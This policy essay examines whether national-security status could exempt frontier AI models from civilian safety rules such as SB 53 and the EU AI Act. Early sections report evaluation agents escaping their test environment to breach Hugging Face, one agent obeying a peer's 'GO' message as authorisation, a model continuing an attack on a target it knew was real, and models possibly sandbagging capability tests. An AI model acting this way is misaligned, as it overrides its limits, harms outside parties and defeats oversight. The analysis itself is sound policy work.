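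OpenAI's account mostly supports this claim. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in July. Unauthorised contact between agents also became more common during the run. The company believes this habit spread from exercises that trained agents to work together.

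The agents' capability mattered too. They found and combined several previously unknown software flaws. A weaker model with the same tendencies would probably have stayed inside the test environment.

But the circumstances of the test also contributed. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Some were impossible, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure in this kind of evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold with the ordinary ChatGPT system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) and harness (the software that connects it to its tools).

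Anthropic's incidents are weaker evidence of misalignment. The company found no sign that a model was pursuing its own goal and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told to break into a target and mistook real companies for simulated ones. That explanation is fairly convincing for most of the behaviour, but less so for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and continued the attack anyway. The internal research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic is rightly cautious about treating this as progress, since the three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

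No outsider has confirmed OpenAI's account of what went wrong in training, because the scope that Wijk and colleagues agreed with the company excluded the training incidents. According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a proper search for root causes would require investigators to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed.

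Training probably gives a model its tendencies, and capability limits how much damage they can do, but prompts, tools and safeguards strongly affect how often those tendencies appear. The purpose a developer declares to a regulator is not one of these causes.

### Would a military copy behave differently?

The legal classification of a system isn't part of the model's input, so GPT-5.2 should respond to the same request in much the same way in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud as in a hospital, if the prompt, tools and safeguards are the same. However, OpenAI's hundredfold result shows how much the setup can matter, and few security agencies will use exactly the same setup as the hospital. They may write their own system prompt, connect the model to classified databases or loosen its restrictions.

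Loosening the restrictions is especially relevant to the July attack. Developers usually make public chatbots refuse requests to attack computer networks, so a military unit that carries out such attacks would need a version without some of those safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran their tests with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened. An offensive cyber unit might want something closer to the July test setup than to ChatGPT. Running the model on an isolated network would lower the risk to outsiders, but OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be isolated.

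Defenders of purpose-based rules can reply that purpose matters because it affects what a model has permission to do, what happens if it fails and who will try to make it fail. An error in a discharge summary can harm one patient, whereas an error in a targeting system can kill many people who had no part in the decision. Tests designed for a hospital might also miss the failures that an army most needs to find.

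In the July attack, one agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on. A foreign intelligence service that planted a similar message in a military agent's data might get the same result. Fewer people have a reason to try this on a hospital's note-taking software.

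These are strong arguments for giving military AI different and often stricter tests, but they don't justify leaving it untested. Evaluators need to know a model's purpose to decide which failures to look for, but a military model can have dangerous tendencies whether or not anyone tests for them.

### Can a model lose its checks while its risk stays the same?

Rules scoped by purpose can miss the risk of a security agency's model being misaligned, unless the EU AI Act still covers the model because it is on general sale, or the agency has equivalent rules of its own. But a purpose-based exclusion applies whether or not the agency has such rules.

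OpenAI's own safeguards had a similar gap. The company used software to monitor the models' written reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not in the July evaluations. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat flattering, because the company improved its monitoring with hindsight. Still, it is evidence that such monitoring could have caught the problem if it had covered the evaluations.

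The same could happen under a security exemption. If a civilian rule required such monitoring, an agency that moved a model onto an exempt network could lawfully stop the monitoring that day, even though the model's tendencies had not changed.

### How do capability thresholds work?

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both classify models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so could pose systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other evidence, such as benchmark results or the number of users. SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

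Researchers often estimate the training compute of a standard language model by multiplying its number of parameters (the adjustable values it learns) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

This model would be above the European threshold but well below the Californian one.

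One big advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, so duties can begin before anyone knows what the model can do. The July incident shows why this matters, because the evaluation that went wrong was itself a test of dangerous capability. A rule that applied only after a model had failed such a test would have come too late for Hugging Face.

Compute is a fairly crude measure of danger, though. Training methods improve, so a later model can match an older one with fewer operations. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, which passes on some of its abilities using little compute. And the thresholds count only the compute used to train a model, not to run it. OpenAI found that the agents mainly responsible for the attack used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning, and by working together they pooled computing power from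 separate tests.

Compute is also a poor indicator of alignment, so two models on the same side of a compute threshold can behave very differently. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but it drove the main attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol agents had a smaller part.

Regulators can instead test directly for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can break into a computer network without help. A US order of June 2026 selects the models it covers by their cyber capability, as measured by a classified benchmark, though R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) notes that the review is voluntary. Cheap open-weight models fall below the order's capability threshold for now. Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI startup Tzafon, told R&D World that small models can't yet find security flaws on their own. If that changed, a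 capability test could cover them even if they used too little compute to meet a compute threshold.

A model's score on these tests depends on how much time, computing power and help the testers give it, and a misaligned model might deliberately do badly. A high score also doesn't mean that a model is misaligned, because a very capable model may stay within its instructions. Scoping rules by capability can identify the models that deserve close examination, but somebody still has to examine how they behave.

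California's SB 53 can apply to a research model that no customer will ever use, because one of its duties covers internal use. The law's strictest duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to McKay's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. These companies must send the state periodic summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

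*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains, however, that the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if they show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company might not have to report a repeat of the July attack. If a company did report one, CalMatters (2025) says the public couldn't obtain the report through a records request, although state legislators and the governor would receive it, possibly with trade secrets removed.

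### Four models under two rules

Two simplified rules show the difference. The purpose rule applies when someone puts a system into use, and it exempts security work. The capability rule covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It applies from the start of training and has no security exemption. Both rules require testing and incident reports. Suppose all four models below exceed the threshold.

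| Model | Purpose rule | Capability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Applies from release | Applies from training |
| Internal research model that is never released | Does not apply, because the model has no declared use | Applies from training |
| Classified analysis model built from the chatbot's weights | Does not apply, though the chatbot's own duties continue | Applies, including after retraining |
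| Model trained only for a defence ministry | Never applies | Applies from training to retirement |

Only the internal research model matches publicly documented harm, and that case is unrelated to national security. Lawmakers could cover such models by applying civilian rules before release, without changing any security exemption. The 2026 incidents are therefore better evidence against rules that start at release than against security exemptions as such.

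The classified analysis model benefits somewhat from civilian rules, at least until an agency retrains it, because the developer has already tested its underlying weights. The ministry's own model doesn't benefit from those rules, so it is subject only to the ministry's checks.

A rule that uses a capability threshold may not cover military models, because lawmakers can also add an exemption based on purpose. California did this in SB 53, which exempts risks from lawful federal activity.

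A rule based only on a model's capabilities would also have drawbacks. It would regulate some powerful models that turned out to be harmless, and it would require a defence ministry to tell at least one outside official that a secret model existed.

### What is known about classified models?

Classified systems have no comparable public record. People know about the July attack because Hugging Face disclosed it, and OpenAI then published its findings and invited independent researchers in. None of this would be likely for a model on a classified network. The damage might stay inside the network, and independent researchers would need security clearance. The lack of reported incidents could mean that military models behave well, that agencies catch problems early, or that nobody has noticed the problems.

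Official secrecy extends to some tests of civilian models too. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The same month, Tucker reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argued that the government doesn't have much to hide yet, because private companies know far more about AI safety than it does. If so, security agencies that test models on their own may be missing a lot.

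No public study appears to have compared the civilian and classified versions of one model, so the claim that they behave alike rests on reasoning and on experiments like OpenAI's. A laboratory with security clearance could give both versions the same evaluation and publish how far the results differed, without revealing what the agency uses the model for.

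## How can civilian frontier AI work gain national-security status?

No American official can simply declare a company's AI work a matter of national security and so free it from civilian rules. The status belongs to particular things, such as a computer system that an intelligence agency uses or a document that an official has classified. A developer can have several of these while the rest of its work stays civilian. There are five main routes:

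| Route | Who decides | Legal step | Used for frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence or intelligence contract | The agency and the developer | A signed contract | Yes |
| Classified network or secure facility | The agency's security officials | Authorisation to run the system | Yes for networks; no publicly known case of training a frontier model in such a facility |
| Joint work with Energy Department laboratories | The department, the laboratory and the developer | A research agreement | The programme exists; no publicly known exemption |
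| Classification or a secrecy order | Officials with classification powers, or the Patent Office at a security agency's request | A classification decision, or an order on a patent application | No publicly known case |
| Government control of a developer | Congress, or owners who agree to sell | A statute or a purchase | No |

### A defence or intelligence contract

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Such a contract changes the agency's duties more than the developer's. If the agency buys and uses the model as part of a national security system, the Office of Management and Budget's rules on buying AI and on high-impact uses no longer apply.

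A developer that sells a model to the Army mostly keeps its own regulatory duties. California's SB 53 still applies except where it strictly conflicts with the contract, and the EU's duties still apply if the model is on general sale. The sale also doesn't exempt the company's research on its next model.

A model that a company trained solely for a US agency would have fewer outside checks. If the company never sold it in Europe, the AI Act wouldn't apply. SB 53 would still apply, but it wouldn't cover risks from the agency's lawful use of the model.

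### A classified network or a secure facility

In May 2026, the Defense Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Agency officials must authorise a system before it runs there, as they did for Microsoft's OpenAI service in the Top Secret cloud. A system that always runs under procedures for classified information is a national security system, even if it only drafts emails. Copies of the same model elsewhere keep their civilian status.

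The June 2026 memorandum NSPM-11 also promotes high-security computing facilities for future AI systems. These could have a larger effect than the networks if developers trained new models in them instead of installing finished ones. However, a company that rented a guarded data centre to train a commercial model would still legally be doing civilian work, because it wouldn't be running the system for an agency.

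*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national-security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Better protection against theft wouldn't exempt a laboratory from any regulation, but it could make a later move to classified work easier because the company would already have cleared staff and secure rooms.

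### Joint work under the Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, using the Energy Department's supercomputers and data. A company usually joins this kind of work through a research agreement, which one of the department's laboratories negotiates and the department approves.

Much of the work is civilian. In August 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) signed a memorandum of understanding with the department's Office of Science on the mission, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. That office mainly funds open research, and a federal laboratory's help in training a model to design batteries wouldn't make the model a national security system.

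The Energy Department also maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is classified from the moment anyone creates it. If a developer and a weapons laboratory trained a model on such information, they would probably have to treat the model as classified too. The federal practices for high-impact AI would no longer apply if the model became part of a weapons system, but SB 53 would still cover the developer.

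### Classification and secrecy orders

Under President Obama's Executive Order 13526 (2009), officials could classify information only if the government owned it, had produced or commissioned it, or controlled it. A company's own training method doesn't meet that test until a contract or other arrangement gives the government control of it.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private inventions, but only those in patent applications. If a defence agency concludes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. In peacetime, an order lasts up to a year, and the office can keep renewing it. AI developers protect much of their know-how as trade secrets instead of patenting it, so a lot of frontier research would fall outside the Act.

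Both measures leave in place any duty to test a model or report an incident, but they can stop a developer from disclosing the results. California's rules on published documents allow for this, but a European regulator might ask for records that a US order forbade the company to hand over. The company would then need permission from the US government, or it might have to withdraw the model from Europe.

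### Government control of a developer

In June 2026, Trump said his administration would consider a plan for AI companies to make the public part-owners, as R&D World reported. A small stake wouldn't change which rules apply to a company.

Full government control of a developer might give its civilian work national-security status, and it could also add some duties. The Office of Management and Budget uses a statutory definition of "agency" that includes government-controlled corporations. A nationalised developer might therefore have to apply the federal safety practices to its ordinary work, which private developers don't have to do. It would also be more likely to escape California's law, because states generally can't regulate federal bodies without Congress's consent.

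A president would probably need an act of Congress to seize an AI developer. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. Presidents have other leverage, including the Defense Production Act, bans on buying a company's products, and export controls.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The government can also examine a civilian model without changing its legal status. Trump set up a system for doing so in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which he signed on 2 June 2026. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count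 as "covered frontier models", and must consult other officials but doesn't need their agreement.

Developers take part voluntarily. They can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they can choose together with officials. This limited release may come before a public launch. An earlier version allowed 90 days of government access. According to R&D World, Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks told him that such a long review would slow American laboratories in their competition with China.

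The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security points out that Trump would have needed an existing or new statute to impose it lawfully.

Still, companies may find it hard to refuse. On 26 June, before the framework was ready, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the administration had pressured the company, and that OpenAI did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". A law firm's analysis on Mondaq says that taking part may prove close to mandatory, because companies that refuse risk national-security scrutiny and reputational damage.

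Officials finished the framework in August but didn't publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could, for example, keep Britain's AI Security Institute from testing an American model before its release. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials compromise by keeping the benchmarks classified but publishing a compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

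A model that the NSA has tested in secret still comes under SB 53 and, if the developer sells it in Europe, under the AI Act. Unlike a legal exemption, which would remove oversight, secret testing adds a check, although a benchmark of hacking ability won't show whether a model pursues aims of its own. The main drawback of secret testing is that hospitals and other customers may never learn the results.

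### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use it for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

After the negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He signed the formal determination four days later, on 3 March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. He relied on two statutes, which let the Defense Department bar its contractors from using the company's products in department work.

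Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On 27 August, a federal judge in San Francisco found the first designation unlawful. The statute behind it concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

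On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation. The statute at issue, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. The majority held that the government didn't have to show malice. It also found no causal link between the designation and Anthropic's public statements. The dissenting judge thought the Act required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

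Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the department can still order its contractors to remove Claude from the work they do for it.

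The Pentagon's best argument is about reliability. The government showed the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Another argument is democratic, since voters can't remove a supplier who blocks a good operation the way they can remove a president who orders a bad one.

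Anthropic's supporters answer that openly refusing a contract term is very different from sabotage. Seventeen former national-security officials told the court that the Pentagon had decided first and found its reasons afterwards. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company that threatened to cut off the government over unpaid bills would also be a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon weakened its case somewhat by continuing to use ClaudeGov, Anthropic's model for government customers, after the designation.

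The Pentagon was entitled to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from another supplier. But the designation also restricted what other companies could use, so it had much more force than a lost contract.

The ruling could also affect how developers train their models. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov after delivery. But according to Mondaq, the majority concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the delivered model. By that reasoning, training a model to refuse dangerous requests could itself create a supply-chain risk. The former officials warned that no company could keep its safety promises if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation.

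### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It has more safeguards than Mythos 5, which shares its base but was offered only to selected organisations. The security expert Alex Stamos said in an interview that Anthropic had retrained Fable to refuse offensive hacking requests and added a separate program to screen users' prompts (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*).

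Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around these safeguards. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary, and the government acted within a day. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

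On 26 June, the government let Anthropic give a limited set of vetted users access to Mythos 5, according to Mondaq. Commerce lifted the controls four days later, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved US organisations. The two sides negotiated in private, so other developers got no clear guidance on how to avoid a similar order.

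A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". If Fable 5 gave attackers a new capability, a quick shutdown was reasonable, since a hearing could have taken weeks. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than a hundred security leaders agreed. Stamos thought Mythos was probably the best model for finding software flaws, but said it wasn't unbeatable. The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

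Rasser, who says he isn't arguing for Anthropic's position, wants Congress to create an agency that can review models and impose proportionate remedies. The Atlantic Council also wants legislation, because a later president could easily undo executive measures.

The export controls added a licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but didn't exempt either model from any civilian rule. SB 53 continued to apply to Anthropic throughout.

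### What the dispute shows about leverage

The administration pressured Anthropic in two markets. The Pentagon placed restrictions on Anthropic's sales to defence contractors, and Commerce cut off its foreign customers. Neither department needed a new law or had to take control of the company.

This pressure makes some of the five routes less voluntary than they appear. A developer that has seen a competitor suddenly lose customers has good reason to accept a contract it would otherwise refuse, perhaps one that keeps faults in the military's version secret. The eight companies signed their agreements for classified networks after the designation, but there is no public evidence that fear of similar treatment influenced them.

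The government's leverage also has limits. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms, won in one court and was still fighting in the other in November. The designation pushed Claude out of defence work, so it probably reduced the share of Anthropic's work with national-security status. Excluding the company would make little sense as a first step if the government wanted to bring a developer's research under military control.

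### The Super Intelligence Force

In September, Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents, according to MeriTalk's *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*. The new term currently has the same legal definition as the old one. He then created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by four officials and chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

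The task force adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. But the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account.

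Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build the system for laboratories to warn the government early about problems such as security breaches and jailbreaks. Michael publicly called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" during the dispute with the company. Some companies may hesitate to report embarrassing failures to him. Intelligence and defence officials may also be quicker than a civilian regulator to classify the reports, even those about models with no military use.

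On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, which include notifying the government. The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. This definition comes close to describing misaligned behaviour, and would probably cover much of what OpenAI's agents did in July.

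The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress, would let some people outside the executive branch learn of serious incidents. According to Tech Policy Press, it would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when the department receives a report of one.

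## How much frontier development could become exempt in a crisis?

In a war or after a serious cyberattack, a government could quickly bring a lot of civilian AI work under national-security contracts. How much of that work would escape civilian rules depends on what one counts. Four quantities could change at very different rates:

- **Use:** the share of all work people do with frontier models that runs on exempt systems.
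- **Training compute:** the share of the computing power for training frontier models that goes to exempt projects.
- **Research staff:** the share of frontier researchers who work on those projects.
- **Leading models:** the share of the most capable models that no civilian rule covers.

If a defence ministry commissioned the world's most capable model for a few hundred analysts, no civilian regulator could examine it, even though it would account for perhaps a tenth of the world's training compute and almost none of its AI use.

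Training compute and leading models probably matter most for the risk from misaligned AI, since that risk depends largely on how a model is trained and how capable it is. The amount of use affects how many people a fault can harm. The share of research staff matters because researchers who move to secret projects can no longer publish what they learn about a model's faults.

### How much is exempt today?

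The exempt share of use is probably very small. Anthropic's share prospectus, as Reuters described it in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, puts government agencies at less than 1 percent of annual revenue. That figure includes civilian agencies, so the national-security part must be smaller. But Anthropic isn't typical, because President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models in February 2026. OpenAI and Google may well do more government work.

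The known defence contracts are also small compared with the developers' other business. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025. Each set a ceiling of $200 million on what the Pentagon could pay. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026), so its contract was worth at most 1.2 percent of that revenue. The four ceilings total $800 million, less than a tenth of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in the same six months.

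The Pentagon's newer agreements with eight companies for its classified networks may be larger. The Pentagon announced them in May without disclosing the payments, and some of the formal contracts were still to come (Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026)).

Contract values can also understate how closely a developer works with the military. Biddle reports that all four 2025 agreements provide for a two-way exchange of data, and the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to intelligence. A contract that barely affects a company's revenue could still take up much of its senior engineers' time.

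The figures for compute are less helpful. Companies own about 80 percent of AI supercomputers, and the government share has declined, according to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, but ownership doesn't show what the machines are used for. A company can train a military model on its own machines, and the Energy Department's supercomputers are also used for plenty of open science. Developers have pledged $2.4 billion of compute to the Genesis Mission, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column. Much of the mission's work is civilian too. The column also cites an unattributed estimate that frontier developers use less than 40 percent of their compute to run models for users. If that is roughly right, most of their compute goes to training and research, which sales figures don't measure.

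Counting the leading models the Pentagon uses would overstate how much frontier development is exempt. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*), so three of the four developers with 2025 contracts had a model there. But civilians use these models too, and GenAI.mil runs on unclassified systems, where the Defense Department must still follow the Office of Management and Budget's safety practices for ordinary work.

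None of these figures measures the exempt share. Calculating it would require information that is partly secret: which training runs each developer reserved for security customers, how much of each model's use took place on exempt systems, and how the agencies classified those systems.

### Legal status can change faster than buildings

A government can change a model's legal status within days or hours, as the Commerce Department did with its June export controls on Anthropic. An agency could probably sign a contract or classify a project almost as quickly if the developer cooperated.

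Moving the work takes longer. On 10 September, more than six months after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, defence undersecretary Emil Michael said about 90 percent of the military's classified work had moved to other companies' models. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that work on the Maven data-analysis system had moved months earlier, so the department could move faster for some important systems. But the department was only replacing one supplier's models with other companies' models on networks it already had.

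Training a new frontier model in a secure facility would be much harder. The government would need a guarded data centre with enough chips and electricity, and the facility could be out of date by the time it opened. According to Longterm Wiki, AI training compute is growing 4.4-fold a year. If that continued, a data centre designed for today's largest training run and built in two years would open when the largest runs used about 19 times as much compute (4.4 × 4.4).

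The government could save time by taking over a commercial data centre and removing the other customers, but it would still need staff with security clearances. Clearances often take months, and foreign nationals generally can't get them. Suddenly classifying a laboratory's research could therefore shut out its foreign employees, perhaps including some of the people who understood the research best.

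Agencies may also find secure systems less useful at first. One US official told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, where they couldn't build AI agents. This is one anonymous opinion, but it suggests why staff might keep some work off government networks even in a crisis.

A project's legal status can change before its security does, so it could be exempt for months while its researchers still worked in the same offices, with the same locks and the same foreign colleagues. It would lose civilian checks before it gained the protection from spies that was supposed to justify the exemption. The US definition of a national security system allows this, because a system can meet the definition without running on a classified network.

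### Three developers in a crisis

The following example is invented. Developers A, B and C hold 40, 35 and 25 percent of the world's frontier training compute. A crisis puts all of A's compute and half of B's under national-security contracts. The contracts cover

40 + (35 ÷ 2) = 57.5 percent of frontier training compute.

A still sells its model to hospitals and banks as well as to the armed forces. B uses its contracted half to train a separate model that only the defence ministry will ever receive. Suppose also that a civilian safety rule covers all frontier training unless an exemption applies, which is broader than current American or European law. The exempt share then depends on how the lawmakers word the exemption:

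| What the rule exempts | A's compute | B's contracted half | Exempt share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any work under a national-security contract | Exempt | Exempt | 57.5 percent |
| Work exclusively for military purposes | Covered | Exempt | 17.5 percent |
| Military use of a finished system, but not training | Covered | Covered | 0 percent |

The amount of work under contract is the same in every row. The first two wordings differ by 40 points, which is A's entire share, because A also sells to civilian customers and so its training isn't exclusively military.

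The wording of an exemption can affect the exempt share more than the amount of work moved under government contract. If the government also put all of C under contract, the contracts would cover 82.5 percent of the compute. Under an exemption for exclusively military work, the exempt share would stay at 17.5 percent as long as C kept its civilian customers. But if A stopped selling to civilians, its 40 percent would become exempt, even if the same developer trained the same model in the same place.

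An exclusivity condition therefore works best when developers would lose a lot by leaving the civilian market. They currently would; replacing Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, for example, would take more than 80 contracts at the 2025 ceiling. But in a severe crisis, a government might order a developer to stop civilian sales, or pay it enough to stop willingly. The condition would then give little protection when the most work was becoming exempt.

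A developer could also retrain a copy of its finished civilian model exclusively for the armed forces. If A did this, the exempt share of compute would stay close to 17.5 percent, because retraining usually takes far less compute than the original training. The exempt share of leading models would rise much more. Originally, A and C had one model each and B had two, and only B's defence model was exempt. A's military copy would raise the exempt share from one in four to two in five. A regulator who measured only compute would hardly notice the change. This is probably the most realistic case, since the Pentagon already uses versions of commercial models tuned for military work.

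Someone would also have to check that B used its defence model only for defence. If B later used the model to write training data for its civilian products, the work of developing it would arguably have served a civilian purpose all along, but a civilian regulator might never find out.

### How much did past crises move?

Governments have redirected research on a large scale before. US federal spending on research rose more than tenfold between 1940 and 1945, and much of the work took place under contract in universities and companies. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product in its peak year, a share equal to about $122 billion today, according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*. NASA's spending at the height of the Apollo programme reached about 0.8 percent, equal to $244 billion today.

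Epoch AI, a research group, also estimates that such a budget, $244 billion a year for three years, would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, thousands of times its estimate for GPT-4. The run would happen only about two years earlier than it would on the existing trend.

Private companies are already spending on this scale. Anthropic has made agreements, some of them conditional, worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade for computing power, chips and data centres, according to a New York Times tally reported by The Indian Express. Spread evenly, the full amount is about $81 billion a year, two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's peak by Epoch AI's measure. The US government had to create most of the bomb industry in the 1940s, but a government that wanted an AI project today would mostly take over capacity that already had customers.

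The early computer and chip industries differ from AI in the same way. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, and air-defence contracts gave IBM much of its early computer business. In the early 1960s, military and space programmes bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American companies made. Their purchases grew over the decade, but civilian demand grew faster, and by the end of the decade they bought well under half. Frontier AI companies found most of their customers in the civilian market first, so the military would have to displace those customers to take as large a share as it had of chips in the early 1960s.

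These figures also measure who paid, not which safety rules applied. There were few civilian rules for an atomic bomb or an early circuit to be exempt from. Nobody wanted to sell atomic bombs to civilians, so their builders lost no income by keeping the work exclusively military, whereas a frontier developer would lose most of its income. Gibbons (2026) argues more generally in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

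### Scenarios for a national AI project

Several writers expect or want the government to go much further, by running frontier development or merging it into one project. Their scenarios help show what an exemption would cover, but they aren't evidence that this will happen.

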